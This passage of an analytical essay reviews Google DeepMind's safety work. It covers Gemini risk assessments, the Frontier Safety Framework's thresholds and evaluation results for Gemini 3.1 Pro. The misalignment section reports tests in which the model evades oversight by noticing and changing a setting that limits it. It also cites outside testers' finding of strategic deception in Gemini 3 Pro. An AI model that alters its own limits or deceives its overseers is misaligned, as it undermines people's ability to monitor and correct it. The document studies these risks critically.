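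*Gemini*, the technical report that lists Dean and Vinyals as overall technical leads, describes the process. Staff first assessed the good and harm a model might do in areas such as child safety, cybersecurity and biological risk. They used these assessments to write model policies on matters such as hate speech and factual accuracy, and the policies also helped them judge whether a model was ready to launch. They then tested the model, tried to fix the problems they found, and tested it again.

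The developers ran some of these tests throughout training and used the results to improve the model. At major milestones, a group outside the development team ran others, including tests for dangerous capabilities. This group kept its questions out of the training data and shared only general findings, so the developers couldn't simply train the model to pass. Partners outside Google designed their own tests to look for blind spots.

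To reduce harmful answers, the team listed about 20 types of harm, collected prompts likely to provoke them, and trained the model on better responses. It reported, without giving a percentage, that this fixed "a majority" of the harmful text cases it had identified in Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. Extra training also cut the share of inaccurate answers on one set of factual questions from 7.9% to 3.4%.

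The report is vaguer about who made the decisions. Google DeepMind's multidisciplinary Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the work against Google's AI Principles, commented on each stage and set targets for some tests, including those on child safety. After the reviews, staff wrote a model card, which records performance and safety results, for each "approved" model. But the team didn't explain who gave the approval or whether the council could refuse it, and didn't describe any role for the co-leads in the reviews. Dean may well have joined these discussions as a technical lead, but the report is not evidence that he did.

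Google did hold back Gemini Ultra, the largest model. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that it still needed safety checks, including attacks by trusted outside testers, and would reach developers early in 2024. This suggests that testing could affect a launch date, although Google was also still refining the model. Google added Gemini Pro to the Bard chatbot in more than 170 countries and territories on the day of the announcement, while the Gemini Team promised fuller details of its safety work in a later report.

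### The Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google again delayed publishing technical details in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview before its general release. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated on 9 May, the company explained that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and would publish the next only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

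A practical reason for this is that a preview may change, and a long report on it would soon be out of date. But a dangerous capability can do harm during a preview too, and outside researchers can't check results they haven't seen. The details mattered more than usual for Gemini 2.5 Pro because, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it was one of the first two Gemini models to set off the company's early warning for cyberattacks.

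### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The early warning is part of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for finding and handling severe risks. The company published the first version in May 2024, five months after the first Gemini models, and has revised it several times since. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April and was the newest on its site a week before Dean left.

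Staff start with a severe harm, then work out how a model could contribute to it and what abilities the model would need to do so. The minimum set of those abilities is a critical capability level. The framework has critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research done by AI.

For each critical level, Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model could reach the critical level before the next full test. Suppose the critical level is a score of 100 and models gain at most 20 points between tests. An alert at 80 is early enough, because a model that scores 79 can't get past 99 before Google tests again. If progress doubles to 40 points, the same model could reach 119. Google DeepMind writes that it may test more often or move the thresholds if models improve too fast for this buffer, but it has to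 notice the change in time.

If a model doesn't reach a critical level, Google treats the severe risks as acceptable. If it does reach one, staff add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process resembles the engineering approach Dean described to Patel, but that doesn't mean he helped design it.

Two of the levels concern the kind of AI Patel asked him about. A model reaches one when Google has used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. It reaches the other when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At either level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Using a model to write its successor's code would presumably count as high-risk use.

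Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One applies to a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. In November 2025 Google had used almost the same words to define a critical level. Although the new label is milder, the rules are stricter, because Google had set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk at the old level and now promises regular assessments, including of how its own staff use such models. But Google dropped a further level in the old framework, for models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs.

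### Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the most capable Gemini model to come out before Dean left. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July model card for a cheaper model, still described 3.1 Pro as the most capable Gemini model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports results in five areas. The model reached an alert threshold only in cyber, and it reached no critical level. For details of the tests, the card refers readers to the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on.

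Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity tasks, up from six for the 2.5 models. Google counted a task as solved if any one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded, which is sensible because an attacker can also keep trying. But Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 tasks in a newer set that simulates whole attacks, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks, but its model card gives no new scores, so readers can't tell how much closer it came to that level.

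The model could give accurate and usable information about weapons, but its instructions for the critical stages weren't complete enough. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses more computing on each answer, it at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, though it did after further analysis. Google then changed its method to give more weight to likely real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below the new alert threshold even though it beat Deep Think on some biology questions. The change is defensible, since answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work and Google kept its safeguards in place, but the result is less reassuring because Google changed the threshold after a model had crossed the earlier one.

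Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people in a study with 610 participants. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The odds that someone changed their mind were at most 3.6 times as high with Gemini as with the flashcards, and the maximum was the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that ratio, for example, if 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 47% of the people who talked to Gemini would too. Google judged this to be below the alert threshold. Flashcards are a weak baseline, and a comparison with a skilled human persuader would be more informative.

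Google tested AI research ability with programming tasks that take people several hours, scored so that 1 matches a human expert's solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Short, well-defined tasks are only part of research, so a model can do this and still be far from replacing a research team. The model card doesn't give the alert threshold, so nobody outside Google can tell how close 1.27 is to it.

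The last area was misalignment, where Google tests whether a model could escape oversight. In one test, a setting limits how much the model can write, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time at this test and two others that no earlier model had solved consistently. In tests of acting without being caught, it did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which had passed only one of four.

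Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro weaken the claim about understanding its situation, but the claim about stealth still holds.

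Google also relied on these results when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. It ran further cyber tests on the new model, but otherwise argued that the model's abilities in the framework's risk areas were not materially greater than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is hard to reconcile with the scores on the same model card. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On a test of long software tasks, they scored 49% and 12%. Neither is the test Google uses for its AI research levels, and the company may have run others that it didn't publish. But Google should have explained such a large gain in machine learning engineering. Google DeepMind (2026) did evaluate the next Flash model, 3.7, which came out after Dean left, and found that it didn't reach any level.

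### An outside rating

The most recent independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index gave Google DeepMind a C (2.01 out of 4.3), the third-best score of nine companies, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). Google DeepMind's best grade was a B− for sharing information, and its worst was a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

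Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that Google DeepMind answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Some indicators measure attitudes more than practice, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also campaigns, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

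The index can't show whether the merger made Google's AI safer. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in November 2024, 19 months after the merger, so there are no earlier grades for Brain and DeepMind. Earlier grades wouldn't isolate the merger's effect either, because models became far more powerful and competition increased over the same period, and nobody can observe a Google that kept the two groups apart. The reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind's leadership for reassuring the public while its commercial conduct and position on legislation contradicted those reassurances. They were writing about the company's leaders in general, not Dean in particular.

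They also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives. The framework supports this criticism, because it requires approval only from "the appropriate governance function", without naming it, whereas the 2023 report named a council. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new tracked levels but found the section on governance thin and saw little accountability to anyone outside the company.

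The reviewers also accused four companies, including Google DeepMind, of weakening earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. Version 3.1 allows Google to take rivals into account when it judges the risk of misuse. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. That can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

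Google was reorganising this work again by the end of August. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described Google's plan to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which raised fears that the team would lose access and independence.
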